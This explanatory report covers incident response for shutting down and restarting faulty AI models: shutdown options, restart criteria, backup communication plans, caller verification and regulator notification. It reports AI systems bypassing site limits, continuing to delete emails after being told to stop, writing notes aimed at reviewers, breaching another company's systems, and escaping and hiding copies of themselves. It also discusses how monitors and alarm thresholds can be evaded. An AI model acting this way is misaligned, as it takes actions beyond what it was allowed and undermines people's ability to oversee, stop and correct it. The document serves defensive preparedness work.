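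The time OpenAI takes to disclose problems has varied widely. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in its upcoming model Astra, a conclusion it had reached only the night before. It took almost four weeks to tell the Australian government about the Medicare breach. A breach at another organisation is harder to announce than a test result because it raises legal questions and may need investigation first. Still, the Australian agency needed the news more urgently than the public needed the test result.

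The best outside check on Anthropic is METR's October 2026 review of the part of Anthropic's risk report on misaligned models, meaning models that pursue goals their developers didn't intend. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from such models was low. METR's best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

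For response planning, METR's comments on monitoring matter more than its overall verdict. METR was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Weak monitoring could delay even a good shutdown plan, because nobody can start the plan until someone notices a problem. If the low risk depends on limited capabilities, it may not last through many more model releases.

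### Should emergency plans stay private?

Labs have good reasons to keep some of this private. Anthropic's policy allows it to redact risk reports to protect public safety, trade secrets and people's privacy, or to comply with the law. It also described its security measures only in outline, saying that too much detail could compromise its defences. The same argument applies to an emergency plan. An attacker who knew which engineer could stop a model, and how the lab would check that person's identity, could impersonate the engineer or try to keep them from answering the phone. Someone who knew the exact level that triggered an alarm could stay just below it.

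Labs also have reasons to keep their public promises flexible. Anthropic found that fixed lists of controls for future models were too rigid, and a response team facing an unfamiliar fault may well have to improvise. Labs also have a legal incentive. Stelling and colleagues note that California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though it is unclear what would count as a violation. A lab's lawyers might therefore think it unwise to promise to stop any faulty model within an hour, even if its engineers could usually do so.

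These arguments justify withholding phone numbers, passwords and alarm settings, but not leaving every question in the table unanswered. A lab could publish the job title of the person who may stop a model and confirm that a deputy covers nights and holidays. It could also publish its target time for a shutdown, the date of its last drill, and whether staff did that drill without the lab's own models. Little of this would help an attacker. Z.ai has already disclosed a 12-hour target for returning to an earlier model.

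METR's review is a workable precedent for checking details that have to stay private. Anthropic let METR, an outside organisation, see material it had kept from the public, and METR then published a judgement that was less flattering than the public evidence. A lab could give a reviewer the same access to its emergency plan and let the reviewer publish whether the plan names someone with the power to act and whether it still works with the lab's AI switched off.

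## Taking a model offline and bringing it back

The person with authority to stop a model also has to decide how much of it to stop. In the invented case, the lab switched off its main model for everyone at 9:10. It could instead have removed the agents' ability to change databases, and the hospital would still have had its summaries and translations. But that would have been enough only if the fault affected nothing else, and at 9:10 nobody knew whether that was true.

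### Six ways to stop

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) describes how a lab can restrict a model it has already released, from blocking one user to removing the model from the market. The table lists similar options from narrowest to widest and adds the lab's own use of its models. Inference means running a trained model to get answers from it. The reversal times are rough estimates for the technical work and don't include the time needed to decide that a restart is safe.

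| Option | What it contains | What customers lose | What responders lose | Time to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block a feature, such as web access | Harm that needs the feature | Products that rely on the feature | Little, unless their tools use it | Minutes |
| Restrict some users | Misuse by people the lab can identify | Service for those users and any blocked by mistake | Little | Minutes, or days if the lab must check identities |
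| Return to a known-good version | Faults that arrived with the newer version | Improvements, and products tuned to the newer version | Evidence, if the lab overwrites the newer version | Hours |
| Suspend one model | Faults specific to that model | Products that name the model | Any tool that runs on it | Hours |
| Stop all inference for customers | Anything the lab's models do for customers | Every product that uses the lab | AI tools at hospitals, regulators and other customers | Hours to days |
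| Stop internal use and training too | Harm by the lab's own agents, and faults that training may be adding | New versions and fixes arrive late | The lab's coding agents, reviewers and monitors | Days to weeks |

Anthropic has used the narrowest option in its own tests. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company cut live web access for internal evaluations after Claude submitted real forms and worked around website restrictions. A block like this fails if the model can reach the web another way, such as through a coding tool that can open connections.

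A lab can restrict some users only if it can identify them. Everyone lost access to Fable after the June order because the lab couldn't tell which users were the foreign nationals it was aimed at. O'Brien and colleagues also suggest an approved list of safety-critical customers who keep access when others lose it. The hospital in the invented case would probably be on that list, but the agents may have changed its records, so keeping it connected could make things worse.

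To return to an earlier version, the lab has to know when the fault began. In February, Anthropic noticed that a model in training was writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that had never mentioned one. Anthropic went back to a copy saved before the model learned to do this, losing three days of training. A fault in a released model could be months old, and earlier versions might share it.

Whichever option the lab chooses, the control should sit outside the model. *Beyond Training* (2026) notes that external controls, such as a gateway that all requests pass through, may be more resilient than controls that depend on the model. Typing "stop" isn't a reliable way to halt an agent. One reportedly kept trying to delete a Meta researcher's emails after being told to stop.

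### The order of work in a shutdown

Someone has to declare the incident, write down the time and name the incident commander. This step fails when everyone waits for proof or for an executive to wake up. Signs of failure are a long discussion of the alarm with no decision, or two people giving opposite orders.

Requiring a pause unless staff can show that an alert is false can prevent some of this delay. Under the monitoring system in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the most serious alerts go to the safety, security and research teams. If the teams cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that an alert is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. By OpenAI's account, the pause depends on staff answering the alert, although Nolan describes it as automatic.

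Thirty minutes is also a long time for an agent. OpenAI aims to send the alert within 30 minutes of its system noticing a problem, so an hour could pass before anyone pauses the agent. An agent that alters a record every two seconds would alter 1,800 in that hour. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) proposes that detection and intervention should be faster than any action that affects safety. For fast agents, software has to block the action before a person reviews it. Anthropic now has a classifier that does this in its internal security tests. A fixed limit, such as 50 changed records per session, is cruder but needs no AI.

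*Saving the evidence* should start immediately, but it shouldn't delay stopping the model while harm continues. Engineers copy the logs to storage that the agents cannot alter and record the exact model version, its instructions, its filter settings and the tools it could use. Running sessions hold information in memory that a restart would erase, so the cloud host should freeze some of the affected machines rather than reboot them. Routine software may still delete old logs or replace machines before anyone intervenes. Gaps in the timestamps would reveal the loss, as would a customer's billing records showing more requests than the lab's logs.

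Switching off the model does not necessarily stop its agents. The software that runs an agent is separate from the model and may run on a customer's machines. It may keep retrying, or switch to another model and resume the task. In June, Anthropic sent new Claude sessions to Opus 4.8, which helped because nobody suspected the agents themselves. At 9:10, the same switch could have let a second model keep changing records with the first model's permissions.

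The lab therefore has to turn off automatic switching for the affected agents, cancel their waiting jobs and revoke the credentials (passwords and digital keys) that let them into other systems. The hospital must revoke any keys it issued itself, because the lab can't. If the database shows changes from the agents' accounts after 9:10, this step has failed. Engineers should also save a list of the tasks the agents left unfinished, for customers to check.

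Cloud platforms and products such as GitHub's Copilot may serve the same model, and the lab has to reach all of the companies that run them. It needs a list of phone numbers that someone answers at night. It also needs a way to prove that a call is really from the lab, since a fake shutdown request could easily cause an outage. A platform may shut the model off late or miss one region. The clearest sign that it is still serving the model is that its usage records keep arriving.

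Finally, someone outside the response team should call the model through every route from an ordinary customer account to confirm that it has stopped. Willison's script did this for Fable by accident in June. A failed call might only mean that the test account has a problem, so the tester should also call a different model that ought to work. If a call succeeds, the tester should check which model answered, because the platform may have substituted another one.

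The tester should report each route separately, since an average can hide a failure. GitHub's *Claude Fable 5 experiencing degraded performance* (2026) describes a partial failure on July 16 that lasted about four and a half hours. The error rate averaged 1.4% but peaked at 30.85%. In a shutdown, a figure of "99% stopped" could likewise hide one cloud region where the model still works normally.

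### Copies the lab can't switch off

A lab can't recall model weights that other people have downloaded. O'Brien and colleagues limit their proposals to models that a company serves through an interface it controls, because restrictions on open-source models are largely unenforceable. The same problem arises if someone steals the weights of a closed model.

The lab can still publish a warning that names the affected versions, ask download sites to remove the files and offer a corrected model. These steps don't stop copies that are already running, so a hospital that runs a downloaded model needs its own way to turn it off and someone who receives the warnings. A local model is a good fallback during a provider's outage because it runs independently of the provider, but this also makes it harder to withdraw.

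Copies that an AI system makes of itself would be harder still to find. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) describes shutdown as technically fairly simple while the system stays inside data centres. For systems that have escaped, it suggests tracing their network addresses and limiting their ability to spread and gather resources. It presents these as initial ideas, not tested tools.

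### Severity scales for loss of control

Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, plans for the extreme case, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. The framework, published in May, has three classes based on how much infrastructure people would have to restrict:

- **Class 0:** local measures, up to disconnecting a single data centre.
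- **Class 1:** significant restrictions on infrastructure, such as shutting down cloud regions or parts of the internet.
- **Class 2:** an emergency shutdown of critical infrastructure, including electricity, that would itself be catastrophic.

The framework also separates accidental from adversarial loss of control. In an accidental case, AI systems may interact too fast for people to intervene, although none of them is working against human control. Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers that trip at a set limit and reset quickly, like the automatic halts on stock exchanges. In an adversarial case, an AI system intentionally undermines human control. The authorities then take increasingly severe steps and keep each one in place until they have verified that the threat is gone, because the system might hide copies of itself and return once the restrictions end.

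This distinction matters most for the restart, because a quick reset would be a serious mistake against an adversary. Responders may not be able to tell the two apart in the first hour. The agents in the invented case may have misunderstood their permissions or hidden what they did, and the early logs could look much the same. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that the framework doesn't explain how to recognise the difference. A cautious lab could use the fast automatic stop in both cases and reset it only after ruling out deliberate evasion.

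The classes are less helpful for choosing a response. They define an incident's severity by the restrictions it merits, so a responder has to know the right response before choosing the class. Gruetzemacher partly resolves this by suggesting that a class of containment becomes worthwhile when the incident does roughly as much damage as the containment would. The 9:10 shutdown would probably fall below the lowest class, since the lab had a straightforward way to regain control.

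The conceptual framework draws on earlier research and on analogies with financial markets, power grids, nuclear reactors and nuclear strategy, not on data from shutdowns or exercises. It does not cover how to detect and verify a loss of control.

In July 2025, the research organisation RAND published broader recommendations in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025). The report found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. It recommends that governments and developers agree on a definition of loss of control and on criteria for detecting it. It also recommends that developers write escalation procedures, practise them regularly and prepare "rapid and flexible" containment measures. Under its recommendations, governments would consider mandatory reporting, set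 up channels for whistleblowers and help protect model weights from theft.

To support these recommendations, RAND's summary points to gaps in companies' published safety frameworks and to research in which models showed signs of deception, self-preservation and autonomous replication. RAND's reports are peer reviewed, but the summary includes no results from a real shutdown and doesn't define "rapid". The report is more useful as a list of what to prepare than as evidence about which measures work.

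Other scales divide incidents differently. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) grades loss of control by degree. China's emergency guidelines for generative AI have four severity levels and include smaller events such as tampering with a model, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026). A lab and two governments could therefore give the same incident three labels. Whatever label they use, their first messages should state what has stopped and what is still running.

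### Stopping early or late

The incident commander may have to decide whether to shut down a model before anyone knows if an alarm is real. Suppose a monitor reports that agents may be corrupting customers' records, and past alarms suggest a 20% chance that the report is correct. Staff need two hours to check, and a real fault would do $500,000 of harm an hour. Shutting down the model causes delayed care and lost work, which might cost $50,000 an hour if customers have good fallbacks or $150,000 if they don't. A third choice is to stop agents from changing databases, which costs $10,000 an hour and prevents 90% of the harm from the fault. The table gives the expected cost of each choice over the two hours, using these invented numbers.

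| Choice | Good fallbacks | Poor fallbacks |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the model now | $100,000 | $300,000 |
| Keep it running while staff check | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Block database changes | $40,000 | $40,000 |

Keeping the model running costs $200,000 because there is a 20% chance of $1 million in harm. Between the first two choices, stopping early is cheaper when:

*chance that the fault is real > hourly harm from the shutdown ÷ hourly harm from the fault*

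The threshold for an early shutdown is 10% with good fallbacks and 30% with poor ones, so a 20% chance justifies one only when the fallbacks are good. Blocking database changes leads to much smaller losses in both cases, but only if the lab has already built that control and is right about where the harm is coming from.

The shutdown may also slow the investigation. If staff lose their AI tools and need six hours to check the alarm, stopping early costs $300,000 even with good fallbacks, so keeping the model running appears cheaper. A lab that has practised investigating without AI can therefore afford to stop sooner.

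The example assumes that harm builds up steadily and that people can repair it later. Stopping early is more attractive if agents could delete backups, copy themselves elsewhere or kill someone. But O'Brien and colleagues warn that in some industries a shutdown could itself cause deaths. The lab may also lose customers to competitors, so it has an incentive to wait too long if it counts its own losses more carefully than the harm to others.

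Past incidents don't yet provide better numbers. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) classifies the responses reported in 6,893 entries from three incident collections. The data show what the media reported, but not whether anyone carried out the response or whether it helped.

### The training pauses of 2026

Anthropic tried a partial stop after Claude took unauthorised actions during security tests. Mills and Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, report that the company paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and briefly paused its own. For several weeks it also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for succeeding, but only in the riskier practice environments. Anthropic told Axios that it wanted time to introduce real-time monitoring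 and strengthen its sandboxes, the isolated systems in which models run.

Most of this training had resumed by August 31, but some high-risk environments were still waiting for human review or a better classifier. The pause covered unreleased models, so it offers little evidence of how Anthropic would manage if its engineers and customers lost Claude.

After its agents breached Hugging Face, OpenAI paused frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more restricted way to run code, then checked each remaining workload separately. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned run was still on hold on August 18. OpenAI gave safety and alignment work priority in the move to more secure systems, which is sensible because those teams may be needed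 to judge whether other work can restart.

Both labs decided on these pauses after the damage was done. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the industry needs predictable and verifiable pacing rather than "ad-hoc decisions to slow down". Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued that a pause should give a lab enough time to meet a reasonable safety standard, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). A fixed two-week pause could be too short or longer than necessary. To follow Toner's advice in an emergency, a lab would have to decide beforehand what standard a restart must meet.

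### Conditions for a restart

Before bringing a model back, the lab should understand the cause of the fault, or at least know the conditions under which it occurs. Anthropic restarted most of its training while it was still analyzing the incidents, relying on new monitoring to catch a repeat. In the invented case, engineers might not know why the agents changed records, but extensive tests might show that the fault appears only when agents have permission to edit. The lab could then bring back the model without that permission.

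People who did not write the fix should test it, though even a separate review can fail. In April, before the security incidents, Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems. Every repaired environment had to pass a new review before it could return, but the company found that reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. A lab could require a written reason and a second reviewer before anyone dismisses a warning.

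The model should return in stages. Gruetzemacher suggests a "safe mode" for diagnosis before normal service, and in June the government let selected US organisations use Mythos again before the public regained Fable. Each stage has to be long enough for the fault to appear. If a fault affects one session in 10,000, a trial of 1,000 sessions has about a 90% chance of missing it. The lab would need about 30,000 sessions for a 95% chance of seeing it.

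For the most serious cases, *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* also requires the operator to audit everything the model did while its safeguards were inadequate and repair the harm before restarting it. That could take weeks at a large lab, and some customers may be worse off without the model. As a compromise, the operator could restore each customer's access once that customer has checked its own records.

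Returning traffic can cause another outage. Suppose a model that normally receives 10,000 requests a minute is off for six hours, and a fifth of the 3.6 million requests it would have received are waiting in queues. If the lab has spare capacity for 2,000 a minute, clearing them will take another six hours. Software that retries every few seconds would add to the load. The lab can readmit customers in groups, starting with urgent services, and pause if errors rise. Customers should discard queued jobs that are no longer useful, such as a request to summarise a patient's medication before a drug round that has already happened.

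One named person should sign the decision to restart. The record should include the model version, the test results, any remaining doubts and the error level that would trigger another stop. For the most serious incidents, O'Brien and colleagues suggest keeping the model off until an independent review approves its return. If a government ordered the stop, as proposed kill-switch laws would allow, an official will probably have to approve the restart too. The cloud host should block its automatic software from restarting the model until it has a copy of the signed decision.

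## Communication channels that survive the failure

The lab has to get its signed restart decision to the cloud host, reach its own staff, warn the hospital and answer the regulator. The failure may have disabled the tools it normally uses for all of these. The Canadian telecoms company Rogers and Amazon's cloud business both had this problem, and detailed accounts of their outages are public.

### Rogers, July 2022

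Early on 8 July 2022, Rogers' mobile, home phone and internet services failed across Canada, cutting off more than 12 million customers. Staff had deleted a filter from some routers, which then flooded the core of the network with routing data until it crashed. Full recovery took about 26 hours. The main source is Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), an independent review for Canada's telecoms regulator, the CRTC.

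Rogers staff relied on Rogers phones and internet connections, so the outage cut them off from each other and from the equipment. The company had few SIM cards from other carriers, and it took nearly five hours to send more to its remote sites. Engineers couldn't see the error logs at first and needed about 14 hours to find the cause.

Rogers took 3 hours 56 minutes to tell the companies that run Canada's 911 networks, 4 hours 11 minutes to tell customers, and 6 hours 36 minutes to tell the regulator. The operator of the public alert system learned of the outage from news reports and had to contact Rogers itself. Rogers's chief technology officer contacted his counterparts at Bell and TELUS, which both run 911 networks, after 77 minutes, but those companies didn't receive the 911 notice until more than two and a half hours later. Rogers argued that its operations centre had no connection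 and could not have sent the notice sooner. More phones would have helped, but Xona Partners concluded that the notice didn't have to come from the operations centre and that Rogers should have given the job to a designated person.

Rogers had held drills before the outage, but they did not reveal that staff had no backup way to communicate. The company later gave everyone on its incident and crisis teams backup service from another company. It also connected its operations centre through other providers, built a separate network for managing its equipment, and began splitting the core so that one fault could not stop mobile and fixed-line services together. According to the CRTC's *Secretary General Letter addressed to Jason Ball* (2024), Rogers has confirmed that it implemented all the measures.

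### Amazon S3, February 2017

At 9:37am Pacific time on 28 February 2017, an Amazon employee mistyped part of a command and removed too many servers from S3, a storage service that many other systems rely on. S3 was working normally again at 1:54pm, 4 hours 17 minutes later, according to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption*. The failure was in one region, Northern Virginia, where it also disrupted other AWS services, including the launch of new virtual servers. AWS did not say how many customers were affected.

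For the first two hours of the S3 outage, AWS couldn't update the status of individual services on its public status page because the tool for editing the page needed S3. Instead, it posted updates on Twitter and in a banner on the page. AWS later changed the tool to run across several regions. It also limited how fast and how far staff could reduce the number of servers.

Using several regions protects the status page if one region fails, but not if a fault affects all of AWS. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes another disruption in Northern Virginia, in October 2025, that lasted about 14 and a half hours. An AI lab would do better to host its status page with a different cloud company from the one that runs its models, and to give the staff who edit it a separate login.

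### One commander, plain words and fixed times

The Incident Command System (ICS) is the standard US method for deciding who does what in an emergency. It grew out of work by California firefighting agencies in the 1970s and is now part of the National Incident Management System. The Department of the Interior's *Emergency Management Policy Bulletin 2026-01* (2026) confirms that the department must still use that system.

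The *Incident Command System (ICS) Training Reference Guide* (2023) from FEMA, the US emergency management agency, makes an incident commander responsible for any job they have not delegated. At Rogers, this rule would have made the commander responsible for the 911 notice if nobody else was. *Lesson 3* of a FEMA online course adds that each person reports to only one supervisor, so a vice-president at the lab should not phone an engineer with an order to restart the model. A commander who goes off shift briefs the next one, and everyone on the response is told about the change.

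When several organisations respond together, ICS allows a unified command, in which their representatives agree on common objectives but each organisation keeps its own authority. This could work well for a lab and its cloud host. It suits a regulator less well, because the regulator may later have to investigate the lab and might not want to share responsibility for the lab's decisions. The regulator could instead send someone to listen to every briefing without approving any decisions.

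FEMA also advises responders from different agencies to use plain language and avoid codes, abbreviations and jargon. A lab engineer who might otherwise write "Rolled back the checkpoint, rotating keys now" could tell the hospital's IT manager, "We have returned to last week's version of the model. The agents' passwords will stop working by 10:00."

ICS divides a response into operational periods, each with its own plan and briefing. After an AI shutdown, the lab could hold a ten-minute briefing every hour at first, then every four hours once the harm has stopped. Engineers can work undisturbed between briefings, and customers know when to expect news. If a scheduled briefing doesn't happen, everyone knows that something is wrong with either the channel or the command.

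After each briefing, someone should write a numbered situation report and send the same text to everyone. One page is enough for the time, what has stopped, what is still running, confirmed and suspected harm, decisions and who made them, and the time of the next report. People who join late will depend on these reports if the AI that normally summarises the incident channel is off. FEMA's rule for the rest of the record is "If in doubt, write it down."

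### A PACE plan for three links

In a PACE plan, according to CISA's *Leveraging the PACE Plan into the Emergency Communications Ecosystem* (2023), the primary channel is the everyday one and the alternate is its backup. The contingency channel is for when both have failed, and the emergency channel is the last resort. CISA sets five tests for a plan:

- People at both ends have working equipment and know how to use it.
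- Setting up a backup doesn't interfere with the rest of the response.
- Each channel can carry the messages that people need to send.
- No channel relies on the path that has just failed.
- The plan names every channel and the trigger for moving to it.

The fourth test is easy to fail because email, Facebook and texting count as only one channel if they all depend on the same phone's data connection.

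The table gives a plan for the invented lab, with illustrative time limits. "Company" means the lab's normal login system.

| Link | Channel | Login | Cloud host or network | AI features | Move to the next channel when |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the lab | Primary: incident chat | Company | Chat vendor's cloud; office internet | Summaries and search, possibly on the suspended model | Nobody acknowledges a test message in 5 minutes, or an outsider may be reading the chat |
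| Inside the lab | Alternate: messaging app on spare phones | Separate accounts | App's cloud; a second mobile carrier | None switched on | Two of the five lead responders don't reply in 10 minutes |
| Inside the lab | Contingency: landline conference call | PIN on paper | Landline network; conference operator | Transcription, switched off | Nobody can join for 10 minutes |
| Inside the lab | Emergency: meeting in a named room, with runners between sites | None | Roads and door locks | None | Last channel; teams follow printed instructions |
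| Lab to major customers | Primary: email to named contacts, copied to the status page | Company for email; separate for the page | Email host; second cloud host; customer's internet | Spam filters and ticket sorting | No person replies in 15 minutes |
| Lab to major customers | Alternate: call to a 24-hour number | None | Phone network | Automated call answering | Nobody answers two calls in 10 minutes |
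| Lab to major customers | Contingency: satellite phone | None | Satellite ground stations, which may need cloud services | None | Neither side can reach the other for 60 minutes |
| Lab to major customers | Emergency: no contact | None | None | None | Last level; the customer disconnects the agents itself |
| Lab to regulators | Primary: call to the duty officer | None | Phone network | Automated call answering | Nobody answers two calls in 10 minutes |
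| Lab to regulators | Alternate: email to a mailbox staffed day and night | Company | Email hosts and internet at both ends | Mail sorting and summaries | No person replies in 15 minutes |
| Lab to regulators | Contingency: satellite phone to the national cyber agency, which passes the message on | None | Satellite ground stations; the agency's own network | None | The agency can't confirm delivery in 30 minutes |
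| Lab to regulators | Emergency: printed notice delivered by hand | None | Roads and building access | None | Last channel; the lab records the delivery time |

Responders call the regulator first because, in the Medicare breach, OpenAI's email went to a public inbox that staff checked once a day. A person has to confirm receipt, since an automatic reply shows only that the message reached a computer. The meeting room needs a door that opens with an ordinary key because electronic locks can fail in an outage, as they reportedly did at Facebook in 2021.

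Several of these channels may depend on the same infrastructure. Sledjeski and Bristow (2025), in *Building PACE Capabilities for the Current Threat Environment*, draw on a 2024 exercise that the US research organisation MITRE held for more than 200 people from 70 organisations. They warn that circuits from two phone companies may run through the same equipment. They accept satellite phones as a contingency channel but not as the last resort, because satellite calls usually pass through ground stations that need power and working networks. Demand may also overwhelm the satellites when many others switch to them.

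Sledjeski and Bristow were planning for cyberattacks that disable communications across whole regions for weeks. Most AI shutdowns would leave the phones working, so a small lab would get most of the benefit from a good primary and alternate channel. The other two channels matter if the incident includes an attack on the phone network or coincides with a disaster. After Hurricane Helene in 2024, 74% of mobile phone sites in western North Carolina were down.

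The AI features can cause trouble even when they work. A mail-sorting tool might file the lab's warning under routine vendor news. More seriously, an agent in the incident chat could read the team's plans for stopping it. The lab should remove AI agents from the chat before discussing containment, and leave the chat if it can't be sure they are gone. Sledjeski and Bristow recommend planning how to move quietly to an out-of-band channel when intruders may be in the network. Responders shouldn't announce the new channel in the old one, so they need to know beforehand where to go.

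Phone calls may also take longer than a plan assumes. If four people call 40 major customers and each call takes eight minutes, including an identity check, the calls take 80 minutes in total. The lab should therefore start with the customers who could suffer the worst harm, even if others pay more. It can also train more callers, since reading out a notice doesn't require an engineer.

A customer needs a rule for when no message arrives. CISA accepts that the emergency level may have to mean no communication, and Sledjeski and Bristow suggest telling people in advance what to do after a set period of silence. In the table, the hospital disconnects the agents after an hour without a message. This could cause needless disruption if the lab's phones are just busy, so the hospital should choose a time limit based on how much harm the agents could do.

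### Priority calls

During a disaster, so many people may use their phones at once that calls don't go through. The United States has two services that give essential staff's calls priority in these conditions, the Government Emergency Telecommunications Service (GETS) for landline networks and the Wireless Priority Service (WPS) for mobile networks. CISA's *Priority Telecommunications Services (PTS) Overview* (2023) explains that GETS users enter an access number and a PIN before the number they want. GETS is free and works from phones worldwide. Carriers waive the charges for WPS, which covers US states and territories.

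Both services are open to governments, non-governmental organisations and 16 critical infrastructure sectors, which include information technology and healthcare. A lab or a hospital could apply for its essential staff, though CISA's service centre decides who is eligible. CISA's *Priority Services* page lists a 24-hour line for technical help, but the centre that handles enrolment is open only on weekdays, so staff should enrol before they need the service.

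Priority calling doesn't help if the network is down or nobody answers. Sledjeski and Bristow still recommend GETS and WPS, but warn that neither guarantees service during a large attack on phone companies. An AI outage alone probably wouldn't jam the phones, so for most labs these services are an inexpensive precaution against a wider crisis.

### How to check who is calling

Suppose that at 9:40 the hospital's IT manager gets a call in the voice of the lab's incident commander. The caller says the shutdown was a false alarm and asks the manager to restore the agents' access. AI tools can now imitate a voice from a short recording and write an email in anyone's style, so a familiar voice or writing style is weak evidence of who is calling or writing.

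The quickest check is for the manager to hang up and call the lab on a number from a printed list. This stops an impostor who has a cloned voice, a false caller ID or a fake number in an email, because none of these controls where the call goes. The manager must also refuse any "new number" the caller offers. A call-back can fail if the list is out of date or if someone has stolen the commander's phone or diverted its calls. It also won't reveal that someone has tricked the real commander.

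The lab and hospital can also share a printed sheet of random codes in advance. The manager asks for the code on line 14, the caller reads it out, and both cross it off. They then swap roles and use another line so that each has checked the other. This stops an impostor who can imitate the commander's voice, or even has the commander's phone, but doesn't have the sheet. It also works over a radio or in a note carried by a runner.

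Codes fail if someone has photographed the sheet, or if staff have saved a copy where the suspect agents can read it. An attacker could also phone both sides at once, pass the real codes between them and change the instruction. The manager can make this much harder by calling the printed number first and asking for the code on that call.

For the most serious decisions, two authorised people should confirm separately. This stops a single impostor, stolen phone or dishonest employee from causing a disaster. It can still fail if both people trust the same doctored dashboard or join the same forged video call, so each should check the facts through a different channel. Requiring two people also slows the response, especially if one of them is asleep.

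The lab and hospital could vary the checks according to how much harm a mistake would do. A forged order to stop the agents would interrupt the hospital's work, while a forged order to restart them could let the damage resume. One verified person might therefore be enough to stop them, but a restart should need two. A hospital that can't work safely without the model might want two people for either order.

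The public can't use code sheets, so the lab should publish every notice on the same page of its own website and link to it from its social media accounts. FEMA says that during a winter storm in January 2014, fake accounts posing as the school system in Fairfax County, Virginia, falsely announced closures. A fake notice that a faulty model was safe again could do much more harm.

### What to keep on paper

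An offline kit lets people start the response when they can't log in to anything. Every page should carry the date of printing. The lab's kit should contain:

- a contact list with at least two numbers for each person, their deputy, and the date someone last called each number;
- the PACE plan, with its triggers;
- a signed page naming who may block a feature, stop a model or approve a restart, and who replaces them at night;
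- prewritten notices for an outage, a suspension and unreliable answers, already translated;
- network diagrams and the dependency map, marked with the shutdown controls and the login each one needs;
- shutdown instructions that an engineer can follow without a search tool;
- blank situation reports, a paper logbook and pens;
- GETS cards, chargers and spare phones on a second carrier.

The hospital needs a smaller kit with the lab's call-back numbers, instructions for disconnecting the agents, and the name of someone on each shift who is allowed to disconnect them. Both organisations should keep the code sheets and emergency passwords in a sealed envelope away from the rest of the kit, because a thief who had both the envelope and the kit could use them together. If an envelope goes missing, they should replace all the codes and passwords in it with new ones.

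Printed contact lists can go out of date without anyone noticing. In the MITRE exercise, many emergency managers and utilities weren't sure that theirs were complete or current, and some no longer kept paper copies. If each number on a list of 20 has a 5% chance of being wrong, there is a 64% chance that at least one is. PNNL, a US government laboratory, recommends keeping offline copies of contact lists, updating them and printing them regularly. One good practice raised in the MITRE exercise was sending every site a new emergency roster each day. Sledjeski and Bristow also suggest weekly mini-drills for every shift, which could be as simple as calling one contact on a backup channel.

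### The first notice

The lab in the invented case could send this at 9:30, twenty minutes after it stopped the model:

> This is our first notice, sent Tuesday at 9:30am Eastern. At 9:10am we deliberately stopped our main model. AI agents using it changed some customers' database records without permission. We don't yet know which customers or records were affected, when the changes began, or why. Immediately disconnect the agents, cancel any keys you gave them, and check urgent records, such as medication lists, against another source. Keep all logs, and do not move the agents to another model. At 10:15am we will update our status page and phone your emergency contact, even if we have nothing new. To confirm that this notice is real, call the number on your printed contact list.

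A hasty notice could be wrong, so it should include only what the lab has confirmed and list the rest as unknown. A lawyer might object that the lab is admitting harm before it has investigated. A vaguer notice might be safer for the lab, but it would give the hospital no reason to check its medication lists before the next drug round.

Rogers's messages told customers about the outage but not how to reach 911 during it, although Xona Partners notes that removing the SIM card could have let some phones use another company's network. Xona also cites a US rule that requires phone companies to warn emergency call centres, by both phone and email, within 30 minutes of discovering an outage that might affect 911. A lab could set itself the same target for warning customers whose work affects people's safety. It shouldn't delay this notice to finish a report to a regulator, which has its own legal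 requirements.

The hospital should also prepare its own messages. In *3 priorities to lock in before the next AI vendor incident*, Nivinskus (2026) advises companies to have legally approved statements ready for an outage, a drop in quality, and a change in price or access. She wrote after Anthropic's April 2026 account of three changes that had made Claude worse. Users had complained for weeks, and the company had at first denied the problem. Nivinskus therefore tells companies to act on staff reports without waiting for the vendor to confirm them. If nurses notice strange entries at 9:15, the hospital can warn every ward before the vendor's notice arrives.

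## Notifying regulators and working with them

In its 9:30 notice, the lab tells customers what to disconnect. It may also have to report the incident to a regulator. The definition of an incident, the deadline and the reporting form vary by law. Most of the new AI laws focus on serious harm, so a lab can lose its whole service without having to report it. A bank that used the model may have to report the same outage within hours.

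### Who has to report, and when

California and New York both define a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) contains the text of California's SB 53, and *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, from Cal OES, the state's emergency office, explains how to file. New York's RAISE Act does not take effect until January 1, 2027, according to New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), but labs need to plan for it now. The EU has the AI Act, a Code of Practice that labs can sign to show they comply with the Act, and the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which covers finance.

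| Rule | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline | Receiving body and route | Does a pure loss of service count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
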